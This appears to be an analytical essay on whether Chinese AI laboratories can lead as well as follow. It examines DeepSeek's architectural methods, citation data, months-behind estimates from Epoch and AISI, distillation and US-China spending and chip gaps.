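Here x is the block's input, F(x) is the change it computes, and y is its output. Because x passes through unchanged, the correction signal can pass back directly, and the block only has to learn a useful adjustment. The team won the leading image-recognition contest that year with a 152-layer network. According to *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026), the transformer then adopted these residual connections, which have been essential to scaling up models such as GPT-3 and Llama.

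The design that Hassabis holds up as the standard includes an invention made in Beijing. The four researchers behind it had trained in mainland China or Hong Kong, which is strong evidence that people trained there can invent. But they did the work more than a decade ago for an American company, which set the research conditions, so it is little evidence of what a Chinese company can do.

### Multi-head latent attention

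DeepSeek's best-known contribution to model architecture concerns memory use. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the attention step computes a key, which helps the model judge whether that token is relevant to a later one, and a value, the information to pass on if it is. Many units called heads do this in parallel. To avoid recomputing the keys and values for each new token, the model stores them in the KV cache. In long texts the cache takes up so much memory that it becomes a bottleneck, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains.

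Google had already developed two fixes. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, and in grouped-query attention, each small group of heads shares a set. Both save memory by storing fewer keys and values, but according to the same review, neither performs as well as full multi-head attention.

DeepSeek found another way, which it introduced with its V2 model in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps:

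1. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token, h, by a matrix that shrinks it to a much shorter vector, c.
2. It stores c and throws away the full keys and values.
3. When it needs them again, it multiplies c by two other matrices to get a separate key and value for each head.
4. It stores a small additional key that records the token's position.

The last step is necessary because the usual method of encoding position can't be applied directly to compressed keys. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's algorithms, also describes this problem.

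A model with 128 heads, whose keys and values are each 128 numbers long, would normally store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. If c has 512 numbers and the position key has 64, it stores 576, about one fifty-seventh as many. This works because the keys and values of different heads overlap so much that a short summary keeps most of their information. DeepSeek's report describes the quality as comparable to standard attention, while the review calls it better. The more modest claim seems safer, even though it comes from the company itself.

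Liang told 36Kr that the idea began with a young researcher's personal interest in how attention mechanisms had evolved, and that DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. If that is accurate, a Chinese company committed people and chips to a junior researcher's unproven idea, which the institutional sceptics say doesn't happen.

Moonshot used the method in its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use it or a similar method, because none of them publishes the design of its best models.

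### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's other widely used method is for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. What counts as high depends on the problem, because a correct answer to a hard question should be reinforced much more strongly than a correct answer to an easy one. The usual approach, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second network to predict the reward the model is likely to receive. This second network can be about as large as the first, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

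Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score depends on how it compares with the others:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for the whole group. Suppose the model tries a maths problem four times and is right once. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change in one update.

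If three of the four answers had been right, each would have scored 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A right answer therefore counts three times as much when it is the only one of the four as when it is one of three. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every r equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Subtracting an average to steady this sort of learning is an old technique. DeepSeek showed that, for language models, a handful of attempts at the same question could replace a whole network. It used GRPO to train R1, and other developers quickly adopted the method. The French company Mistral trained its Magistral model with a modified version in 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to learn from all of them.

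### Hyper-connections and cheaper attention

More recently, researchers in China have reworked the residual connection, the single stream of information that runs past the layers in a standard network. Researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which widen this stream into several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. This gave better results in principle, but training was unstable because the mixing repeats at every layer. If each mix enlarges the signal by only 5%, the signal is almost 19 times too large after 60 layers.

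*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper that lists Liang as an author, solved this by requiring that each mixing matrix have no negative entries and that every row and column add up to 1. Suppose two streams carry the values 10 and 2, and each new stream takes 70% of its own old value and 30% of the other's. The new values are 7.6 and 4.4, which are closer together but still add up to 12. Multiplying any number of these matrices gives another matrix of the same kind, so the signal cannot blow up however deep the network is. To get such a matrix, DeepSeek makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times over.

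Other researchers started improving on this within weeks. Yang and Gao avoided the repeated rescaling by building the matrix out of simple reorderings of the streams. *KromHC* (2026) pointed out that the number of reorderings grows from 24 with four streams to 40,320 with eight, and proposed a more compact construction. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) objected that DeepSeek's constraint restores stability but limits what the network can express. In an image-classification test, *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) reported a small but consistent improvement over DeepSeek's procedure, even when that procedure used 30 rounds of rescaling. These follow-up papers are a sign that specialists found the idea worth working on, but they don't show that any leading American laboratory uses it.

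The main steps in this line of work, from residual networks through ByteDance's proposal to DeepSeek's fix, came from Beijing or from Chinese companies. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese researchers only refine ideas from abroad.

DeepSeek put the result into V4, along with two new forms of attention. One compresses each short run of tokens into a single entry and uses only the entries that seem relevant, while keeping the most recent tokens uncompressed to preserve nearby detail. The other compresses far more heavily but uses every entry. With a million tokens of context, the larger version of V4 needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The company also adopted Muon, a training algorithm that the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators published in 2024 and that Moonshot adapted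 for large language models.

Latent attention, GRPO and V4's attention all save memory or computation, as Lin's explanation predicts. The constrained hyper-connections are a partial exception, since they are meant to improve the model and not just save resources. But Yao could cite the same list as proof of his complaint that Chinese teams are excellent at optimising within an existing framework. The list does count against a mentality that avoids new ideas altogether. A fairer test of Hassabis's explanation would be whether these laboratories did riskier research if they had more chips.

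### What counts as a breakthrough

If only a new paradigm counts as a breakthrough, the record so far favours the sceptics. American companies introduced the transformer, which V4 still uses, and led the way in both eras the moderator in Beijing described, pre-training and then reinforcement learning. But three advances are a very small sample. If Chinese laboratories had had a one-in-four chance of making each one, they would still have missed all three 42% of the time, and most of today's Chinese developers did not exist when Google published the transformer. The record therefore fits a late start about as well as it fits Hassabis's view.

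A lower standard is whether a method improves on the best available capability. Few Chinese methods have met it. DeepSeek itself places V4 about three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning tests. But it reports that V4 beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of very long texts, which would be an advance in one area if outsiders confirmed it.

Chinese laboratories clearly invent if invention also includes combining many improvements to achieve something that none of them achieves alone. *DeepSeek-V4* calls its cheap handling of a million tokens a "breakthrough". Google had offered contexts of that length since 2024, but DeepSeek made them much cheaper than in its own earlier models and published the method. Cost determines whether a model can work through a large body of code or continue a task for days.

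Hsu (2026) discussed the constrained hyper-connections in a podcast episode on the state of AI that summer. He had become very impressed with DeepSeek and called its researchers "rather brilliant", but he did not put their work in the same class as Einstein's special relativity, because they had combined ideas already in the literature on neural networks and linear algebra. He also sympathised with the mathematician Terence Tao's suggestion that most human research recombines existing ideas and that people overestimate how often anyone thinks of something wholly new.

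The transformer, like DeepSeek's work, recombined existing ideas, including attention and residual connections. The Google team's insight was that a model could rely mainly on attention, without the step-by-step processing used in earlier language models. It looks like a different kind of achievement from DeepSeek's mainly because of what other people later built on it, which took years to become clear. Hassabis may be right that nobody in China has produced a new transformer. But few people could have recognised the transformer's importance in 2017, and a Chinese paper published last year might prove equally important.

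However, because American laboratories are secretive, comparisons of published methods overstate China's relative strength, as do counts of conference authors. Hsu remarked that when he wants to explain an architectural advance in detail, he usually has to pick a Chinese one. American companies may have made a dozen comparable improvements since 2023 that nobody outside them has heard of.

### Whether AGI needs another invention

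Nobody knows whether today's methods are enough to reach artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that leading figures in AI disagreed sharply at Davos in January 2026 over how close current models are to human intelligence.

If existing methods are enough to reach artificial general intelligence, inventions like DeepSeek's are the right kind, but they may not help China get there first. V4's savings let the same chips process about 3.7 times as many very long-context tokens as before. That is impressive, but it wouldn't close even the low end of the compute gap that Lin described. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so a laboratory in California can apply the same savings to many more chips while keeping its own inventions private. Publishing is an odd choice for a company trying to win a race, although it makes sense for one that wants recognition, recruits and users.

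If AGI needs a new paradigm, the past record favours the United States, and so does the preference for certainty that Yao described. All the participants in Beijing who discussed the next paradigm mentioned some form of learning that continues after training. Yao thought imagination was the main bottleneck to this, because nobody had yet defined what such a system should be able to do. Extra chips would let more people work on that problem but would not solve it.

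A laboratory could reach AGI first without inventing the paradigm that leads to it. Google published the transformer, but OpenAI, a much smaller organisation, turned it into ChatGPT before Google had a comparable product. A Chinese laboratory could overtake an American inventor in the same way, but only if it learned of the idea early enough. OpenAI could read Google's paper, whereas DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to match o1, which took about four months from the preview. A four-month delay could be too long if the new paradigm was already close to AGI when it appeared, but if years of engineering remained, the follower would have time to overtake.

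AI systems may also soon do the inventing. Hsu chose the hyper-connections as his example because he could imagine an AI system proposing such a change to its own architecture, testing it on a small model, and building the next version with whatever helped. He thought current systems were not quite good enough to do this but might be in a year or two. He also thought the best possible architecture could be ten or a hundred times more efficient than today's. If he is right about both, the search for that architecture will depend less on how many original researchers a country has and more on how good its models already are and how many chips it can spare for experiments.

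## How close Chinese papers and models come to the frontier

Papers and models show what engineers can do, so they ought to be better evidence of talent than exams or staff lists. But a model also depends on the chips its developer could get and on what the developer borrowed from rivals, and a paper's citation count depends on who cites it.

### Papers and citations

China publishes more AI research than any other country. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, Stanford's yearly statistical report on the field, has these figures:

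| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2021 | 33 | 64 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

The shares of papers are rough estimates, because they cover only work in English and Stanford HAI could not assign 39% of the papers to any country. Among those it could assign, China's share is about 29% and America's about 12%. The American share fell by three percentage points in the same year that the unassigned share jumped, so missing data may explain part of the fall.

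America's share of citations is 1.7 times its share of papers, while China's is 1.2 times, so American papers are still cited more on average. China has almost caught up in the list of the 100 most cited papers, which is a better guide to the top of the field. But papers by companies alone fell from 17 of the 100 in 2021 to six in 2024, even though companies now make over 90% of notable models. Company secrecy may be one reason for the drop. If all eleven missing papers were American, they would account for about three-fifths of America's decline from 64 papers to 46. Universities, which don't build frontier models, produce more of the list than companies do.

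The count of notable models also has problems. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. The totals also vary, probably because Epoch keeps adding to its database. Stanford HAI's website gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for the same year, though the ratio barely changes. Alibaba had eleven models on the list and Anthropic had seven, but this doesn't show that Alibaba's best models were better.

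### Citations from home

Chinese researchers also cite one another heavily. *Paper Tiger?*, by Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, calculates how many citations each country's papers should receive given the relative size of the countries, and treats departures from that norm as home bias. China had the largest home bias of any major country, in nearly every scientific field studied. After correcting for this bias, the paper ranks China fourth for citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The bias was already strong in 2000 and has grown steadily since, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Noahpinion's *Is the West falling behind in science?*

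A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose China writes 20% of the world's papers and every paper has the same number of references. Chinese authors give half their references to Chinese papers, and everyone else gives 15%. China's share of all citations is then

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 15% = 22%

which is higher than its share of papers. If Chinese authors cited Chinese work only as often as foreigners do, the figure would be 15%, well below its share of papers. In the AI Index, China's share of citations is only slightly higher than its share of papers, so even a moderate home bias could account for the whole difference.

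However, the correction can't separate excessive citation at home from neglect abroad. An earlier study of chemistry, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022), found that in the raw data Chinese papers received half as many citations from the United States as papers from other countries. The Chinese papers may have been less useful, or American chemists may not have read them. The fourth-place ranking also covers science as a whole, so China could rank higher or lower in AI.

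China seems to produce a lot of AI research, including some of the most influential in the world, but citation totals probably exaggerate its lead. Adoption by foreign companies is better evidence than citations, because a developer like Mistral has no reason to use a Chinese training method that doesn't work.

### What a lag in months means

The AI Index compares models by their scores on Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model scored fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026, the best American model, from Anthropic, led the best Chinese model by 2.7%, and Stanford HAI (2026) concluded that China had nearly erased the American lead.

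A percentage means little on this scale, because its zero point is arbitrary. It is more useful to convert a difference of d points into the share of votes the stronger model should win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 300-point gap in 2023 gives the American model about 85% of the votes. If the leader in 2026 had around 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, which gives the leader about 56% of the votes. Models can get similar shares of the votes and still differ in ability, because people asking everyday questions often can't tell a very good model from a fairly good one. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, its smaller and cheaper version, about 56% of the time, yet OpenAI's mini models do quite a bit worse than the full ones on some other tests.

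Most analysts therefore measure the gap in time, counting the months between a leading model first reaching a score and the follower matching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best American model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if the leader has just made a big advance.

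The lag also grows between releases. If a Chinese developer matches a five-month-old American model and then releases nothing for three months, its lag grows to eight months, even though its engineers may have made steady progress. The lag therefore looks smallest when measured on the day of a Chinese release.

### The general estimates

Epoch AI avoids this last problem by averaging the daily lag over a period. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch doesn't limit the comparison to China, but the top open-weight models in its data for the period were Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and then K2.6.

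The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these trials. A model that is probably worse can pass this test. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months, which seems a fairer measure of how long Chinese developers take to match a given model.

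The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Zhang's account of benchmark targets at ByteDance is consistent with that explanation.

Over a longer period the Chinese lag looks bigger. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to a forum post by gmays that links to an Epoch comparison of the two countries (*Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*). Epoch put the lag for open models at only three months from January 2023 to October 2025, but those included American models such as Meta's Llama.

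### Tests of hacking and spatial reasoning

Governments have tested Chinese models most thoroughly on cyberattacks, because they worry about misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and puts the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

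AISI's first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro was further behind on this test than AISI's headline range suggests.

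The longer task is closer to what AGI would require, because the model must plan and work for hours without help. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking knowledge or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so their true ability is probably slightly higher.

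V4-Pro was extremely cheap. A long run cost about $85 with Opus at list prices and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Epoch's more recent results suggest a gap at the upper end of AISI's range or slightly above it. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, by then the strongest open model in its cyber index, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In September, it had found open models about seven months behind at working out from photographs how IKEA furniture is assembled, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

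| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
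| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The table suggests that China lags by roughly half a year, and by longer on hard tasks that no developer could practise for. It doesn't show that the lag is growing, because the rows measure different skills by different methods and the two hacking estimates overlap.

### Kimi K3

How close Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, comes to the frontier depends on the test. Interconnects reported that it ranked second on the testing company Vals AI's index, third on Artificial Analysis's and first in a contest for coding web interfaces. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) considered K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. They were much less impressed by DeepSeek's R1, which they said nobody had used for economically valuable work.

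AISI and its American government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested K3 on hacking. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5, according to TechInformed. The later steps are harder, so K3 was further behind than it appears from these averages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that K3 also failed at the hardest levels of ExploitBench, a test of turning a software flaw into a working attack.

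In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks later, and took this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But Amodei's estimate was about hacking, where K3 was still far behind.

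In other evaluations, CAISI found that earlier DeepSeek models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so it isn't a neutral judge of American and Chinese products. Its finding on DeepSeek's costs is also hard to reconcile with the price AISI gives for V4-Pro, though that is a newer model. The K3 results are less likely to be biased because CAISI produced them jointly with Britain's AISI.

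K3's high rank in July did not last either. Later in 2026, its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 18 points below the best public American model on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates compare models that the testers could use. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, and that this makes the measured gap smaller than the real one.

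The lag measured from public releases is off by the difference between how long American and Chinese developers hold finished models before releasing them. If American developers wait three months and Chinese developers wait one, a measured lag of six months is really eight. Nobody outside the companies knows either delay, and the comparison leaves out models that are never released. For a race to AGI, the relevant lag is the one between finished models, released or not, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model in its own research.

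### How much distillation contributes

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training their models on Claude's outputs. If Anthropic is right, some of what those models can do comes indirectly from American engineering, not Chinese engineering.

Anthropic competes with all three companies, so its accusation alone is not proof. Text from Claude and ChatGPT is also common on the web, and anyone who trains on web pages picks up some of it unintentionally. But that would not explain the 100 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected from its interactions with Claude. Together with Zhang's account from ByteDance, this suggests that the practice is real and fairly common, though it is harder to tell how much it adds.

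To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, including any worked reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This skips much of the expensive trial and error through which the original model learned what works. Distillation needs surprisingly little data. Epoch cites a case in which about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have had 25 times as many.

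The best public evidence on what gets transferred comes from smaller Qwen models trained on R1's answers:

| Model | Active parameters | Maths problems (MATH) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small model kept most of R1's skill at MATH but very little of its ability in science, which was tested with four-option questions where guessing would score 25%. Distillation seems to transfer a way of working through problems much more easily than broad knowledge, so it can make a model look closer to its teacher on popular tests than it is in general use.

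Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch essay, guessed that distillation could make a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but not remove it. He also pointed out that good reasoning usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, and that developers have to build the systems for this themselves. Zhipu AI and MiniMax still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could get what they needed by copying.

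Interconnects argued that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree" and that Moonshot had mainly done a good job of scaling up known methods. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks. American developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would see few good examples of hacking. But Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking, and the test results fit both explanations.

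Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, says Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers and strong models of their own. It thinks distillation shortens the last and most expensive stretch between a strong model and one near the frontier, and expects American countermeasures to make distillation slower and more expensive but not to end it. If Chinese models fall much further behind as these defences tighten, that would suggest their developers relied heavily on distillation, although a worsening chip shortage would have the same effect.

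### Following and leading

The half-year lag is strong evidence that Chinese engineers can follow the American frontier. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have repeatedly built models that match what the best American laboratories had recently achieved, without access to their code and with far less compute. Distillation makes this easier, but someone still has to design the model, prepare the data and keep a huge training run from failing, which companies with weak engineers could not have done again and again.

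The lag is much poorer evidence about whether the same people could lead. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute would probably be behind even if its staff were better, so the length of the lag alone doesn't show how much is due to talent and how much to chips. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute is more informative. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used almost the same amount of training compute. The Qwen model scored 146 and the OpenAI model 141. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, also came out in July 2025 and scored 147, with perhaps a hundred times as much training compute as the Qwen model.

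These comparisons somewhat overstate how close China is to the frontier. OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away, Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Alibaba's model may have benefited from distillation or from training aimed at public benchmarks. Still, the results are hard to explain if the quality of its engineers is China's main weakness.

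The last months of the lag should be harder to close than the earlier ones, so it would also be wrong to extend the trend and predict that Chinese laboratories will overtake the leaders. In AISI's tests the lag fell from about eight months to about five and a half, taking the middle of each range, and at that pace it would disappear in a little over two years. But a follower knows that its goal is achievable, can often guess the method from what the leader has revealed, and can train on the leader's outputs. A Chinese laboratory that drew level would lose all three advantages and have to choose its own direction for the first time.

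None of the lag estimates includes a Chinese model that was first to do something important on a test no developer had seen in advance. Such a result would be direct evidence of leading. The nearest case is on Arena, which ranks models by votes on everyday answers. R1 briefly matched the best American model there in February 2025, and according to Stanford HAI, the two countries have traded places at the top several times since. These votes are weak evidence of who would reach AGI first.

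## Money, chips and how much talent matters beside them

A Chinese laboratory that is half a year behind the frontier might lack good researchers, chips, or the money to pay for either. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage holds back the result, so adding more of the others helps little. If chips are China's binding constraint, the quality of its engineers would make little difference. The three shortages also overlap, because a laboratory with money can buy chips only if someone is allowed to sell them, and researchers learn by running experiments on chips.

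### What companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of as much as $725 billion in 2026, largely to build AI data centres, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. The nearest Chinese total is 19% of that. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

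ByteDance isn't listed, so Rhodium's total apparently leaves out China's biggest spender. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company had increased its budget, and The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* put the new budget at more than 200 billion yuan. People familiar with the company's plans told Bloomberg that it was discussing spending as much as $70 billion, though they called this preliminary. Adding ByteDance raises the Chinese total to between 23% and 29% of what the four American companies plan to spend. Rhodium puts China's AI build-out lower, at 15% to 20% of the American level, probably because many other American companies are building data centres too.

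| | Latest full year | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About $25 billion (2025) | $30 billion to $70 billion planned |
| Alibaba | 126 billion yuan, about $19 billion (to March 2026) | 68 billion yuan in April to June |
| Tencent | 79 billion yuan, about $12 billion (2025) | 53 billion yuan in April to June |
| Rhodium's 13 listed companies | About 460 billion yuan, or $69 billion (2025) | 932 billion yuan, or $139 billion, expected |

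The spending gap between American and Chinese companies seems to have narrowed. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*, UBS put spending by leading Chinese internet companies at about 400 billion yuan that year, a tenth of their American peers' spending. But these estimates depend heavily on what the analyst includes. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* reported that Bank of America thought Chinese AI capital spending might reach 700 billion yuan in the same year.

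Much of China's apparent catching up in spending is also very recent or still only planned. The investment bank Jefferies found that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together increased their capital spending by 105% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while the three biggest American cloud businesses increased theirs by 88%. Over the previous four quarters, however, Chinese spending grew by 30% and American spending by 76%, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力，BAT二季度资本开支同比增105%，长期投入仍较美国同业克制* (2026).

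### State money and start-ups

People who expect Beijing to make up the difference often cite its science budget, which is a poor measure of AI spending because it covers every field of science. In 2025 China set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology, and Shenzhen created a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*.

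A more relevant figure is the 2 trillion yuan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026 for a national network of data centres, to be built over five years with at least 80% domestic chips. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, noted that officials had announced the figure 18 months earlier as a projection of total investment. That is roughly $60 billion a year, which Trivium called "peanuts" next to American spending. State money can still matter for projects that private investors avoid. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* mentions data centres and power grids as long-term projects that state money can support.

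Chinese start-ups are at a greater disadvantage than China's big companies. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times as much. These totals exaggerate the overall gap because they don't include what ByteDance or Alibaba spend from their own profits, but they describe a young laboratory's situation fairly well.

Chinese laboratories have raised much more in 2026. DeepSeek's first outside round brought in roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and valued it at about $52 billion, according to a regulatory filing described by the newsletter writer Linas. The round equalled 60% of the previous year's total for the whole country, although about 20 billion yuan came from Liang Wenfeng himself. Z.ai and MiniMax raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January. According to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*,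 competition from well-funded rivals, including Moonshot and Z.ai, pushed DeepSeek to take outside money.

These companies are short of revenue. By spring 2026 Z.ai was earning just over $250 million a year from selling access to its models and MiniMax just over $150 million, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元*. Rhodium put the recurring revenue of all Chinese models at $10.7 billion a year, about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together report. It also calculated that the laboratories' revenue covers less than 8% of the 13 companies' spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing will probably limit China more than chips will in the long run.

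He may be right about start-ups, but the large companies have more money to spend. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, noted that Chinese cloud companies have large cash reserves and pay for much of their AI spending themselves, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms’ AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026). Still, Alibaba can't double its spending every year. Its profit fell by 75% in the second quarter, and it sold $10.2 billion in new shares to pay for AI. American companies are also under strain. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 91% in the same quarter.

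### Why the totals mislead

A dollar buys different amounts of computing in China and the United States. The Straits Times notes that data centres cost much less to build in China, and quotes the analyst Ke Yan, who thinks the gap between the two countries is narrower than the headline spending figures suggest.

Chip prices can cancel this advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American data centre costs $100 million, including $60 million for chips. If everything except the chips costs half as much in China, the same centre costs $80 million. But if a Chinese buyer must pay 50% more for the same chip performance, because domestic chips are less efficient or imported ones are scarce, the total rises to $110 million. Part of ByteDance's budget increase likewise reflects higher memory chip prices rather than more computing power.

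Wages also complicate the comparison. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on doctoral students, who presumably cost much less than experienced staff in California, although top researchers in the two countries now earn fairly similar amounts. Local governments may also provide cheap land, electricity or computing vouchers, which counts of private investment exclude.

Only part of companies' capital spending is for AI, and only part of that is for research on new models. CIW's *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs* reports that Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on AI in 2025. That equals less than a quarter of its capital spending. Jefferies notes that Chinese companies can recover the cost of their chips through better-targeted advertisements and shopping recommendations. This makes the investment safer but leaves fewer chips for training frontier models.

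### Chips and export controls

The United States restricts exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines needed to make comparable ones. Chinese companies have partly got round this by renting Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the American government moved to stop them, and Tencent and Alibaba warned that this would slow their growth in AI, as Stan reported. The government could go further. By July it had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

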